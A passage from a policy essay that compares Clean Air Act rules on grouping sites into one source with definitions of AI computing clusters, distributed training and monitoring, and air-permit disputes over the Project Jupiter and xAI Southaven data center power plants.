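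The second route, a new regulation, avoids most of these problems. In 2016 EPA argued that *Summit* limited only its interpretation of an undefined word, and that an agency could give a word a special meaning by defining it through public notice and comment. This answers the dictionary argument well and fits Edwards's suggestion of a rule that aggregates by function. But the definition must still fit the four nouns the statute uses to define a source.

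EPA's position on that point in 2016 relied on *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Chevron* concerned the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*'s method in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's experience and must respect any discretion that Congress actually gave it.

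A functional rule would therefore depend on whether judges thought the linked sites together formed a "facility" or "installation". EPA could point out that *Alabama Power* left it room to consider more than proximity and ownership. That argument would probably work better for the two halves of Shell's refinery than for American Soda's mine and plant, which are at least 35 miles apart.

*Loper Bright* did not reopen earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, including the 2018 ruling on the uniformity regulations. If EPA revived the functional test, it could therefore probably still apply it outside the Sixth Circuit while following *Summit* inside it. Neither *Kisor* nor *Loper Bright* governs how state courts treat a state agency's reading of state rules. For now, a functional test is more likely to remain in use in state programs than at EPA.

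### Three designs for an adjacency test

EPA and the courts have left three tests for adjacency to choose from. The first is proximity judged case by case, as in the 2019 memorandum. The second is a fixed distance plus shared equipment, as in the oil and gas rule. The third is functional relation, which EPA used for decades and some states may still consider. The table applies each test to the same sites, as if the test covered every industry, and its last row is hypothetical.

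| Sites | Nearness, case by case | Quarter mile plus shared equipment | Functional relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit's plant and its nearest well, 500 feet apart | Probably one source | One source | One source |
| Summit's plant and its farthest well, eight miles apart | Separate | Separate | One source |
| Alcoa's two smelters, 3.4 miles apart | Probably separate | Separate | One source |
| Ultra's eight stations, 0.78 to 4.43 miles apart | Separate | Separate | Separate, except perhaps the three linked pairs |
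| Two well sites 1,000 feet apart that share nothing | Possibly one source | Separate | Separate |

The first two designs differ more in how easily an owner can predict the results than in the results themselves. Under the 2019 memorandum, someone with two plants half a mile apart has to ask the regulator whether that is near. Under the oil and gas rule, the owner of two well sites can usually work out the answer from their coordinates and a list of equipment. This precision also makes the rule easier to avoid, since the owner can put a second site 1,321 feet away or give it its own tank. Neither step would necessarily work against a functional test, but that test requires the regulator to find out how the sites operate and to check again whenever that changes.

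## Linked data centers under each reading of "adjacent"

The pipes in Summit's gas field served only one operation, so the sites that shared a pipe were also the sites that worked together. A fiber-optic cable between two data centers doesn't show that they work together, because it may carry a training run, nightly backups or customers' email. Two data centers can also train a model together over the ordinary internet, without a dedicated cable.

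The functional reading of "adjacent" therefore splits in two for computing. Sites could count together because a dedicated link joins them, or because their chips are doing the same job. Air law has two other designs, one based on nearness alone and one that requires sites to be within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment. That makes four readings, and the same chips can add up to a different total under each. Drafters of compute rules have already had to choose between conditions of this kind, but their texts do not cite EPA's source test, so the comparison is only an analogy.

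### From one data center to a network

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered machines in a single data center that were connected by networking of over 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training (Federal Register, 2023).

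An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about 101,000 of them would reach 10^20. But the order did not specify which number format to use. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and at that speed about 50,500 would be enough. A company with 60,000 H100s in one building could not have told from the definition whether it had to report them.

The order required machines to be "transitively connected", so if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, the first and third belong to the same cluster. EPA refused to join oil and gas sites through such chains. The order allowed them, but only within one data center.

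In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) drops the single-data-center condition, raises the minimum link speed to 300 Gbit/s, and keeps the 10^20 figure and the word "transitively". The bureau gave no reason for either change. Under the new wording, a cluster could have extended from one campus to the next over any distance, provided that every link was fast enough.

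The wording also left room for a dispute like the one over "adjacent". The proposed regulation referred to "data center networking", while the bureau's summary said only "networking". A company with fast fiber between two campuses could have argued that a long-distance cable is not data center networking. If it had won, that interpretation would have restored the single-site limit.

Companies would have filed quarterly reports that included anything they planned for the following six months. A 29-day training run can start and finish between two reports, but the earlier report would usually have included the plan for it. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the mandate behind the proposal.

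A more recent US definition returns to the single site, though for a different purpose. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, defines a data center project as "a facility" that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. The order is meant to speed up construction, so developers would prefer to be above this threshold. A company with two linked 60-megawatt sites might want them to count as one facility, as General Motors and Shell once did with their plants, but the definition leaves unclear whether they can.

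### Three ways to be one cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

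Under the draft, chips form one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

1. they are physically co-located;
2. the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s; or
3. they are "networked to perform workloads together".

EPA groups units only if they meet all of its criteria, and the 2023 order also required all its conditions at once. MIRI's list instead gives alternatives, any one of which is enough, so adding another can make clusters larger but never smaller.

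| Text | Location | Link speed | Joint work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | One data center, required | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | Not considered | 10^20 operations a second |
| 2024 proposal | Not considered | Over 300 Gbit/s, required | Not considered | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| MIRI draft | Co-location is enough | Over 25 Gbit/s is enough | Enough by itself | More than 16 H100-equivalents |

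Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so people with a few chips at home would not form a cluster by accident. They based the limit of 16 on how long a training run would take. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the treaty's threshold for monitoring training runs, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. A lower limit would catch more clusters, but inspectors would struggle to find them. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, but finding one may be quite difficult when it has fewer than 100.

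The draft also avoids the confusion over number formats in the order. It scores a chip by multiplying its speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so an H100 gets the same score at 16 bits as at 8 bits, where it runs twice as fast.

The draft does not define "physically co-located". One of its examples is three servers in the same building, which leaves unclear whether two buildings on one campus qualify. This ambiguity matters less than it did for Summit's wells, because sites that fail the first condition may still meet one of the others.

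MIRI's definition also lacks a criterion for control. It covers "any set of AI chips", so under a literal reading, three eight-chip servers in one building form a cluster even if three unrelated companies own them. That may be acceptable in a treaty used mainly to decide which buildings inspectors visit. A rule that placed duties on a developer would need a control criterion, or it could make each of the three companies responsible for the others' chips.

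### How far apart developers train

OpenAI and Google have both trained models across several data centers, a practice that seems to predate GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google used several sites for its first Gemini model, though the number of sites and the distances between them are not public. It also quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Companies need not lay all the cable themselves, because large amounts of unused fiber are already in the ground across the United States, according to Kryś and colleagues.

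Microsoft, Google and other large companies are building interconnected sites that each draw about a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Ten of them could share a training run that would otherwise need 10 gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) outlines such a run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers before they distribute training that widely, so a regulator is likely to see companies link a few very large sites first.

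Training runs over the ordinary internet remain much smaller, but they have improved since the 10-billion-parameter models of 2024. The largest published run using the new low-communication methods, Covenant-72B, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), it matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size. Its training compute was less than a hundredth of a 10^26 threshold but nearly half of MIRI's 10^24 limit.

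In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in internet-based training runs was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the largest models. At those rates the internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will this decade because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. For now, a rule with a high threshold therefore mainly needs to cover single companies with several big sites, while a rule with a threshold as low as MIRI's also needs to cover loose networks of small sites.

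### Bandwidth as a sign of joint training

All three cluster definitions use link speed, on the theory that chips need fast connections to train together. How fast depends on how much data the sites exchange and how often. The time to send one full set of updates is roughly:

seconds = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 6.4 × 10^12 bits. Sending it takes 21 seconds over a 300 Gbit/s link, a little over four minutes at 25 Gbit/s, and about 18 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). In conventional training, the copies of the model synchronize after every step, perhaps every ten seconds, so even the fastest link is too slow. But if the sites synchronize only once every 38 minutes, as they did for INTELLECT-1, the 25 Gbit/s link is busy about 11 percent of the time and works well. A limit on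 link speed therefore depends on which training method its author had in mind.

Epoch AI calculates that conventional training of a 671-billion-parameter model over a 60 Mbit/s home connection would take 5,000 years. Researchers have since trained models that synchronize only once every 500 steps, and others have cut the numbers they send from 32 bits to 4. If both savings applied in full, training would take about 15 months. Nobody has shown that they do for a model of that size, but it would be unwise to write a rule that assumes they never will.

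With these methods, however, using eight groups of chips instead of one has the same effect on the model as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that using 10,000 groups would be like cutting it by a factor of six.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two connected machines with two AI chips each. Conventional training of a model with 8 billion parameters sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering users' questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Synchronizing only once every 500 steps during training cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The training was still easy to detect because each synchronization produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, well above the limit of 1 megabyte a second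 that they suggest for distinguishing training from answering questions.

This is encouraging, but a test on four chips and a small model is weak evidence about a production data center. Among permitted tasks, generating images came close to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks, might not stand out as training because it consists largely of generating answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. Their monitor also ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could falsify the readings.

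The measurements also show how permissive the speed limits in the three definitions are. Even the conventional training run averaged only 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, or 16 to 24 Gbit/s, which would fit through a link just under MIRI's 25 Gbit/s. The spikes from low-communication training need less than 2 Gbit/s. Training larger models involves sending more data, but MIRI was sensible to include a condition based on joint work in case the speed condition failed.

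Rahman is more pessimistic about bandwidth, judging that a determined developer could too easily evade caps and traffic monitoring, and prefers to track chips and limit the memory of unregistered clusters. The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 8 Mbit/s limit would apply inside a data center whose operator had agreed to it, whereas Rahman considers a developer who has made no such agreement and is evading the rules using scattered sites with ordinary 100 Mbit/s connections.

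Bandwidth is therefore useful evidence when an operator cooperates, but it makes a poor definition. Two sites may train together even over a slow link, and a fast link may carry only backups.

### Five sites with one owner

Suppose a rule applies at 100,000 H100-equivalents and one company controls five sites. Common control is then settled, and only the reading of "adjacent" can change the result. (The threshold and all the sites are invented.)

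| Site | H100-equivalents | Distance from A | Connection to A | In the training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | – | – | Yes |
| B | 30,000 | 0.2 miles | Shared cooling plant and a dedicated cable | Yes |
| C | 20,000 | 0.2 miles | Ordinary internet only | No, serves users |
| D | 50,000 | 12 miles | Dedicated fiber | Yes |
| E | 80,000 | 700 miles | Rented capacity on a telecom company's network | Yes |

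No site reaches the threshold by itself. The four readings group them as follows:

| Reading | Sites counted with A | Total | Above 100,000? | Chips in the run but not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness alone | B, C | 110,000 | Yes | 130,000 |
| Quarter mile plus shared equipment | B | 90,000 | No | 130,000 |
| Dedicated link | B, D | 140,000 | Yes | 80,000 |
| Joint workload | B, D, E | 220,000 | Yes | None |

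At the speed and running time of the earlier examples, each H100-equivalent performs 10^21 operations during the run, so the whole run takes 2.2 × 10^26 operations. A regulator that counted only A and B would find 9 × 10^25 and conclude that the run was below a threshold of 10^26.

The actual definitions would also give different results for these sites. Under the 2023 order, the company would have had nothing to report, because no single data center reaches 101,000 H100s, the threshold when counting 16-bit operations. Under the 2024 proposal, A, B and D would have formed one reportable cluster if the links between them ran at more than 300 Gbit/s and long-distance fiber counted as data center networking. Site E would have joined them if its rented capacity was equally fast. MIRI's draft would cover each of the five sites on its own, since even the smallest, C, has 1,250 times the limit of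 16 H100-equivalents. Its three alternatives matter for much smaller collections of chips.

### What each reading gets wrong

If "adjacent" means nearby, the rule correctly applies here, but only because C brings the total above 100,000. C has nothing to do with the training run. If the company sold C or had built it ten miles away, the total would be 90,000 and the rule would not apply, even though the run would be the same.

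The effect of leaving out D and E depends on what the rule requires. If the developer has to test the finished model, counting A, B and C may be enough, because there is only one model to test, whichever chips trained it. But if the rule lets a regulator halt the chips in a group, stopping A, B and C would leave 130,000 H100-equivalents, more than the threshold, free to continue the run.

The quarter-mile design correctly leaves out C but has the worst result overall, since none of the five sites would be regulated. Its second condition also needs rewriting for computing. Two wells that share a tank are probably parts of one operation, but two buildings that share a cooling plant or a substation may be unrelated, since even separate tenants of a single data center share both. A shared tank corresponds more closely to a shared store of training data, or to the server that combines the copies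 of the model, and neither has to be within a quarter mile.

A quarter mile is also too short for the largest sites. Transformer compares the size of multi-gigawatt data centers to half of Manhattan. On a campus that large, the centers of neighboring buildings might be more than a quarter mile apart.

Counting sites with a dedicated link as adjacent brings in D, which both distance tests miss. In this example it includes nothing it shouldn't, but only because the company uses its dedicated cables for training. D would still count if its fiber carried only backups. The problem grows with the size of the company. A large cloud provider may link all its data centers through a private network for ordinary business reasons, and this reading would then treat its data centers around the world as one site. A company could also avoid aggregation by replacing its own cable with rented capacity, as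 the company in this example uses for E.

The joint-workload reading gives the right total here almost by definition, because the example is meant to find all the chips in one training run. It has two weaknesses. If "workload" includes serving users, a company that spreads its chatbot's traffic across all five sites has a joint workload of 240,000, even when it trains nothing. The answer can also change overnight, for instance if C joins the run.

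Adding up raw capacity also overstates what scattered chips can do. Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 is for eight groups, so the factor for four sites should be smaller. Even dividing 220,000 by 1.5 leaves about 147,000, well above the threshold. The result could be different for a volunteer network of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 10,000 places, which would do the work of fewer than 17,000 chips in one place if Epoch AI's factor of six is right. A rule could discount scattered chips for this reason, but regulators would have to revise the discount whenever training methods improved. Counting the chips in full is simpler and safer.

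### Does computing need a nearness test?

Distance matters in air law for a reason that mostly does not apply to computing. Pollution from neighboring plants mixes, and people nearby breathe the total. That is why a PSD applicant has to analyze the air at the proposed site and why thresholds are lower where the air is already poor. Two plants 700 miles apart do not add to each other's local pollution in the same way, so regulators lose less by treating them separately.

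A model that can help someone build a weapon is the same model whether its developer trained it in one building or in four cities. Distance hardly affects the training either. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel through 700 miles of fiber, which is negligible next to a ten-second training step. The cost of carrying enough data between distant sites is the limit, and a developer can reduce it by synchronizing less often.

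This contrast is only partial, because local effects do not fully explain the air test. The test also depends on ownership and industrial codes, so two factories with different owners can stand side by side and pollute the same air without becoming one source. The D.C. Circuit mentioned proximity because it helps to identify a plant, and EPA later favored it partly because it is easier to judge than function. A compute rule could likewise use distance because it is easier to judge, even if distance is unrelated to danger.

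Nearness also makes some duties easier. For example, inspectors can visit A, B and C in one trip. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips into fewer places because concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. The company could also probably run a cable over the 0.2 miles from A to C quickly and cheaply, so C is a better candidate than most for the next training run. In air law's terms, nearby chips are part of a site's potential even when the site isn't currently using them.

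These are good reasons to register sites by location, but not to leave E out of the total. A rule could require each large site to register, and then add up the sites that work together on a training run to decide whether a company's run has crossed a threshold. The company would register all five sites and count all but C towards its run.

Data centers have local effects, including electricity demand, noise and exhaust from backup generators. For these effects, a nearness test makes as much sense as it does for a factory. The generators at A and E should not count as one source of air pollution merely because the chips at both sites are training the same model.

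### If networks connect everything

In *Summit*, the American Petroleum Institute objected that pipelines connect nearly everything. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller makes a similar objection about computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce compute rules through hardware. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so a government that wanted to regulate all of it would need complete control over networked computers of every kind, which he considers unrealistic. The review calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature.

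One of the two objections is about definition, and it defeats any rule that counts sites together merely because a network joins them. The 2024 proposal set a minimum speed but still had a mild form of the problem, since a chain of links could join many sites that had no work in common. The joint-workload reading avoids the problem. In the example, all five sites are on the internet, as are millions of other computers, but this reading counts only the four that are training the model.

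A better definition does not remove the other objection, which is about enforcement. To know which chips are working together, a regulator needs some information about all the chips that might be. How much it needs depends on the threshold. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing worldwide at the end of 2025. That total could form at most 157 separate groups of 100,000, and the largest single sites held about 300,000 each. Watching for groups of that size is a big job, but a far smaller one than controlling all distributed computing. With MIRI's limit of 16, the same total could form as many as 980,000 groups, which makes Mueller's objection much harder to answer.

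Distributed training could push regulators towards the lower thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a system of limits would need extra monitoring or restrictions if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models across individually permitted clusters. One option is to lower the size below which clusters escape monitoring, but the paper accepts that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The hardware review adds that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

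So Mueller is right that regulators cannot track joint work across every small collection of chips. His objection is weaker for runs that need a few very large sites, as the biggest runs still do, because a regulator that already knows where A, D and E are has a manageable question to ask about them.

### Putting the functional test into the text

EPA lost in *Summit* because it tried to read a functional test into the word "adjacent". A new compute rule can include an explicit functional test. MIRI's draft does so with the phrase "networked to perform workloads together", and an official applying it to A and E would not have to argue that sites 700 miles apart are adjacent.

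A statute that regulated "clusters" without a definition of that kind would invite the same dictionary argument that Summit won, because "cluster" ordinarily means a group of things close together. A court could then hold that E belongs to no cluster but its own. An agency might add a functional definition by regulation, but since *Loper Bright* judges would decide for themselves whether the statute's wording permits it. It would be safer for the legislature to put the test in the statute.

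MIRI's wording would still need work before it could be used in a rule like the one in the example. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that nobody has written yet. A fuller version might count chips at different sites together if they help train the same model, regardless of the distance or type of connection between them. This would cover A, B, D and E but not C. It would also exclude a chatbot service that runs at several sites, because serving users does not train the model.

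The rule would need to define some of its terms. "Take part" should cover any site that calculates changes to the model, and drafters would have to decide whether it also covers a site that only produces training data. "The same model" should include copies that start out separate and that the developer merges later. Otherwise the developer could claim that each site was training its own model until the merge.

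The hardest term to define is the period over which chips count. Suppose the company trains a model first on A and B, then on E, and finally on D. The sites in use at any one time have 90,000, then 80,000, then 50,000 H100-equivalents, so a regulator that counts only chips working at the same moment never counts 100,000. To prevent this, the rule could add up every chip used at any stage, which again gives 220,000. A threshold on training operations handles this case more simply, because operations add up across sites and stages. If each stage lasts 29 days, the total is 2.2 × 10^26, the same as when all four sites train at the same time.

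## Keeping each permit just below the threshold

After regulators decide which units count as one source, they must calculate how much that source could emit. An owner can lower the figure by agreeing to run the equipment less. An owner can also divide a project between two permit applications, or argue that some of the equipment needs no permit. Two large AI data center projects, one in New Mexico and one on the Mississippi-Tennessee border, have led to disputes over the last two approaches.

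### Forty generators

Potential to emit starts from the assumption that equipment runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. Suppose a data center has 40 diesel backup generators and each emits 20 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. Together they emit 800 pounds an hour, or 0.4 tons. The annual total depends on how many hours the regulator assumes (the generators are invented, and the site is in an area that meets the air standards):

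| Hours a year for each generator | Tons a year | Title V, 100 tons | PSD, 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760, the full year | 3,504 | Major | Major |
| 500, EPA's default for emergency units | 200 | Major | Not major |
| 200, under an enforceable limit | 80 | Not major | Not major |

Nobody runs backup generators all year, so the first figure is unrealistic. EPA's default of 500 hours is meant to cover a very bad year, and records of local power cuts can justify a different number. The 200-hour figure is a binding limit rather than an estimate, and by accepting it the owner avoids both major-source permits.

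The owner should be sure that 200 hours is enough. In spring and summer 2026 the Department of Energy ordered some grid operators to have data centers switch to their backup generators as a last resort during extreme heat. EPA treats those hours as emergency use, which its engine standards do not limit. But a 200-hour cap in a permit is a separate condition, and hours run under such orders could use it up unless the permit exempts them.

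### Why a voluntary limit is lawful

EPA's rules allow a source to accept a limit to stay below a threshold, though the practice may look like a loophole. The PSD regulations treat a restriction on operating hours, like pollution control equipment, as part of a source's design if it is enforceable. EPA describes its 1995 guidance on the subject as a framework for sources to "legally avoid" Title V requirements. The public benefits from the lower limit, since a data center that could have emitted 200 tons in a bad year is now allowed to emit only 80.

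A regulator must be able to check the limit. EPA's 1989 guidance says that a cap on tons per year is not enough by itself, because nobody can read a year's emissions off a generator. The permit should instead restrict something an inspector can verify, such as operating hours, fuel or output, and require the owner to keep records. For the 40 generators, that could mean an hour meter on each one and a monthly log.

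The period a limit covers also matters. If the 200-hour count reset every January, the owner could run every generator for 200 hours in December and another 200 in January, emitting 160 tons in two months. In its guidance, EPA therefore prefers limits that cover a month or less. Where only an annual limit is practical, it recommends a rolling total, which adds each month to the eleven before it.

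In its inspection policy, EPA also recommends a full inspection at least every five years for sources that rely on such limits and could still emit at least 80 percent of the Title V threshold. At 80 tons, the data center in the example would just meet that cutoff.

### Project Jupiter's two gas plants

Project Jupiter is a data center campus under construction in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, for OpenAI and Oracle. In late 2025, a company affiliated with its developer, BorderPlex Digital Assets, applied for air permits for two gas plants with a total of 41 turbines. The plants would have supplied more than 2.8 gigawatts to the campus and nothing to the public grid. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*, one application listed 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other 249.97. The PSD threshold for plants of this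 type is 250 tons, and the two together would have emitted almost 499.

The state's Air Quality Bureau had already agreed that the plants were separate sources. In a letter that the applicant attached, the bureau acknowledged that both would power the same campus but relied on the fact that their parcels did not touch. BorderPlex gave an engineering reason for the layout, saying that the data center buildings had to stand very close together and that the remaining land had room for the plants only at two locations about 1.25 miles apart.

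Critics thought the developer had split the project to avoid review. Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told the Journal that a single application would have triggered "all kinds of thresholds for additional review". Under PSD, that review would have included an analysis of the local air and a limit based on the best available controls. In KANW's *Data center Project Jupiter’s greenhouse gas emissions could rival NM’s largest cities*, Maslyn Locke, a lawyer for residents suing the county over the project, doubted that plants so close to the limit could stay below it, because everything would have to go perfectly.

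The margins were tiny. A plant listed at 249.97 tons a year was 0.03 tons, or 60 pounds, below the threshold. At that rate it would emit an average of about 57 pounds an hour, so the margin was roughly one hour's emissions.

Figures this close to 250 suggest that someone sized the plants to fit the threshold. Doing so is no more unlawful than accepting a 200-hour limit, and it doesn't show that the two plants were one source. The state's reason for separating them is the weaker part of its position. New Mexico uses the federal wording, which covers properties that are contiguous *or adjacent*, so parcels that don't touch can still count together. The bureau also needed to conclude that 1.25 miles was too far to be adjacent.

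It could have defended that conclusion. The distance is five times the limit for oil and gas sites, and under EPA's 2019 memorandum on adjacency, distant sites don't count as adjacent just because they work together. New Mexico was free to consider how the plants worked together anyway, but that might not have made them a single source either. If one shut down, the other could presumably have kept running, much like Ultra's compressor stations in Pennsylvania.

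The critics' best argument might have been that the campus connected the two plants. If the campus touched both plants' land and all three were under common control, the support-facility rule could have given each plant the campus's industrial code. The three would then have been a single source on contiguous land, however far apart the two plants were. The reported objections concern the two permits and don't include this argument.

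The developers dropped the gas plants before the state decided. In *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*, Bowling (2026) reported that Oracle and BorderPlex had announced a single plant in April 2026. It would use fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it, and needed a new application. In *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan*, Robin (2026), writing for Oracle, said the company wanted to lower local emissions and water use, and expected about 92 percent less nitrogen oxides than under the original plan. If that reduction is measured against the 499 tons in the two gas applications, the single plant would emit about 40 tons, far below the 250-ton threshold, and there would be no reason to split it.

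Greenhouse gases fell much less, from about 14 million tons a year to 10 million. In *Energy expert tells NM lawmakers Project Jupiter could roll back air quality*, Bowling (2026) reports that David Baake of the conservation group Western Resource Advocates told lawmakers these emissions would exceed those of all the state's existing power plants combined. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone can't make a plant a major source for PSD.

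New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the permit process for the new application in August 2026, as Davis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*, and unanimously let it resume in September, according to Salas (2026) in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*. In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed some estimates of pollutant concentrations doubling in recent modeling. The state scheduled a public hearing for December 7, according to Bowling (2026) in *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*. The finished buildings still had no power in early November, when both the state and the developers asked to postpone the hearing, as Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public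 hearing on Project Jupiter*.

### Turbines on trailers in Southaven

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is now part of SpaceX. Its gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, powers data centers just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. The dispute there is about whether the turbines need permits at all, because they sit on trailers.

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that it didn't need an air permit for the turbines. News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that the exemption required the turbines to be mobile and to run for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines. Rozier's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reports that it had 46 by May 2026, and that the agency said xAI had no duty to report new ones. Court filings put the number at 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's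 *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April 2026, when there were 27 turbines. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) estimates that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the PSD threshold of 250 tons. That averages 63 tons per turbine, so four average turbines would reach the threshold.

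In their complaint, the plaintiffs rely on federal standards for gas turbines, under which a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". They add that Mississippi's list of permit exemptions covers mobile sources but not temporary use, and that the site looks permanent because it has concrete pads, transformers and gas lines. The turbines are also hard to move. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs' description in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

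xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026) summarizes its main argument, that the turbines are "mobile sources" under Mississippi's own air rules and therefore need no permit to build or operate. The state agency had accepted this reading. xAI also warned that a sudden loss of power would largely shut down Grok.

The federal government then tried to end the suit, supporting its motion with a declaration from the Pentagon. On October 20 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but not dismiss it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she also denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case and rejected the mobile-source argument, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.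 Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP had also asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continues. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, lists no decision on that request on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

The plaintiffs have the better argument about the word "stationary", since the federal definition was written to cover a turbine on a trailer. The 12-month time limit was not firm either. In July 2026 the state let 13 turbines run past it, three of them for up to five more months.

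Ownership matters little in this dispute, but how regulators group the turbines may matter later. In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the same site. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports critics' objection that the state had left out emissions from the trailer-mounted turbines already there. Those turbines have the same owner, land and purpose as the permanent ones, so if they count as stationary, it is hard to see why a regulator should count the two groups separately.

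Neither side appears to have argued that the plant and the data center across the state line are one source. The NAACP identifies the gas plant as the source and bases its figures on the turbines alone. It has little reason to argue for combining the two sites, because 1,700 tons is enough to make the plant a major source without counting the data center's equipment.

One could argue that the plant and the data center are a single source. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech owns the plant, which satisfies common control, and a plant built to power the data center could share its industrial code as a support facility. Only adjacency would be in doubt. The federal definition makes no exception for state lines, but two agencies would have to permit one source, and they might disagree about what counts as adjacent.

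### What EPA does about circumvention

EPA has several ways to stop owners from dividing up a project or accepting a limit they don't mean to keep. The first is to treat related projects at an existing major source as one. Such a source needs PSD review for a change that adds a significant amount of pollution, which for nitrogen oxides means 40 tons a year. Suppose a refinery installs a heater in March that adds 30 tons a year and another in October that adds 25. Neither needs review on its own, but if they count as one project, they add 55 tons a year and may need it.

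Regulators combine changes that are "substantially related", under a policy that EPA wrote in 2009, suspended, and brought into effect in 2018. They look for a technical or economic connection, such as two heaters feeding the same new production line. Being built around the same time is not enough. If changes are three or more years apart, EPA presumes they are unrelated, though evidence can show otherwise.

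Under this policy, EPA judges how pieces of equipment work together. In 1980, it considered that kind of judgment too subjective for defining a source. The question is narrower here because the equipment already belongs to one source, and the owner's plans and budgets usually show whether the changes are related. The policy covers only changes within one source, so it can't join two separate ones and would not have helped the critics of Project Jupiter's two gas plants.

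A second safeguard applies when an owner wants to loosen a limit. Under the PSD regulations, if a source becomes major only because a regulator relaxes an earlier limit, the owner must go through review as though construction had not yet begun. Suppose the owner of the 40 generators later asks to run them for 700 hours a year instead of 200. Their potential to emit would rise from 80 tons to 280, and the owner would need the PSD permit that the original limit made unnecessary, even though the generators were built years earlier.

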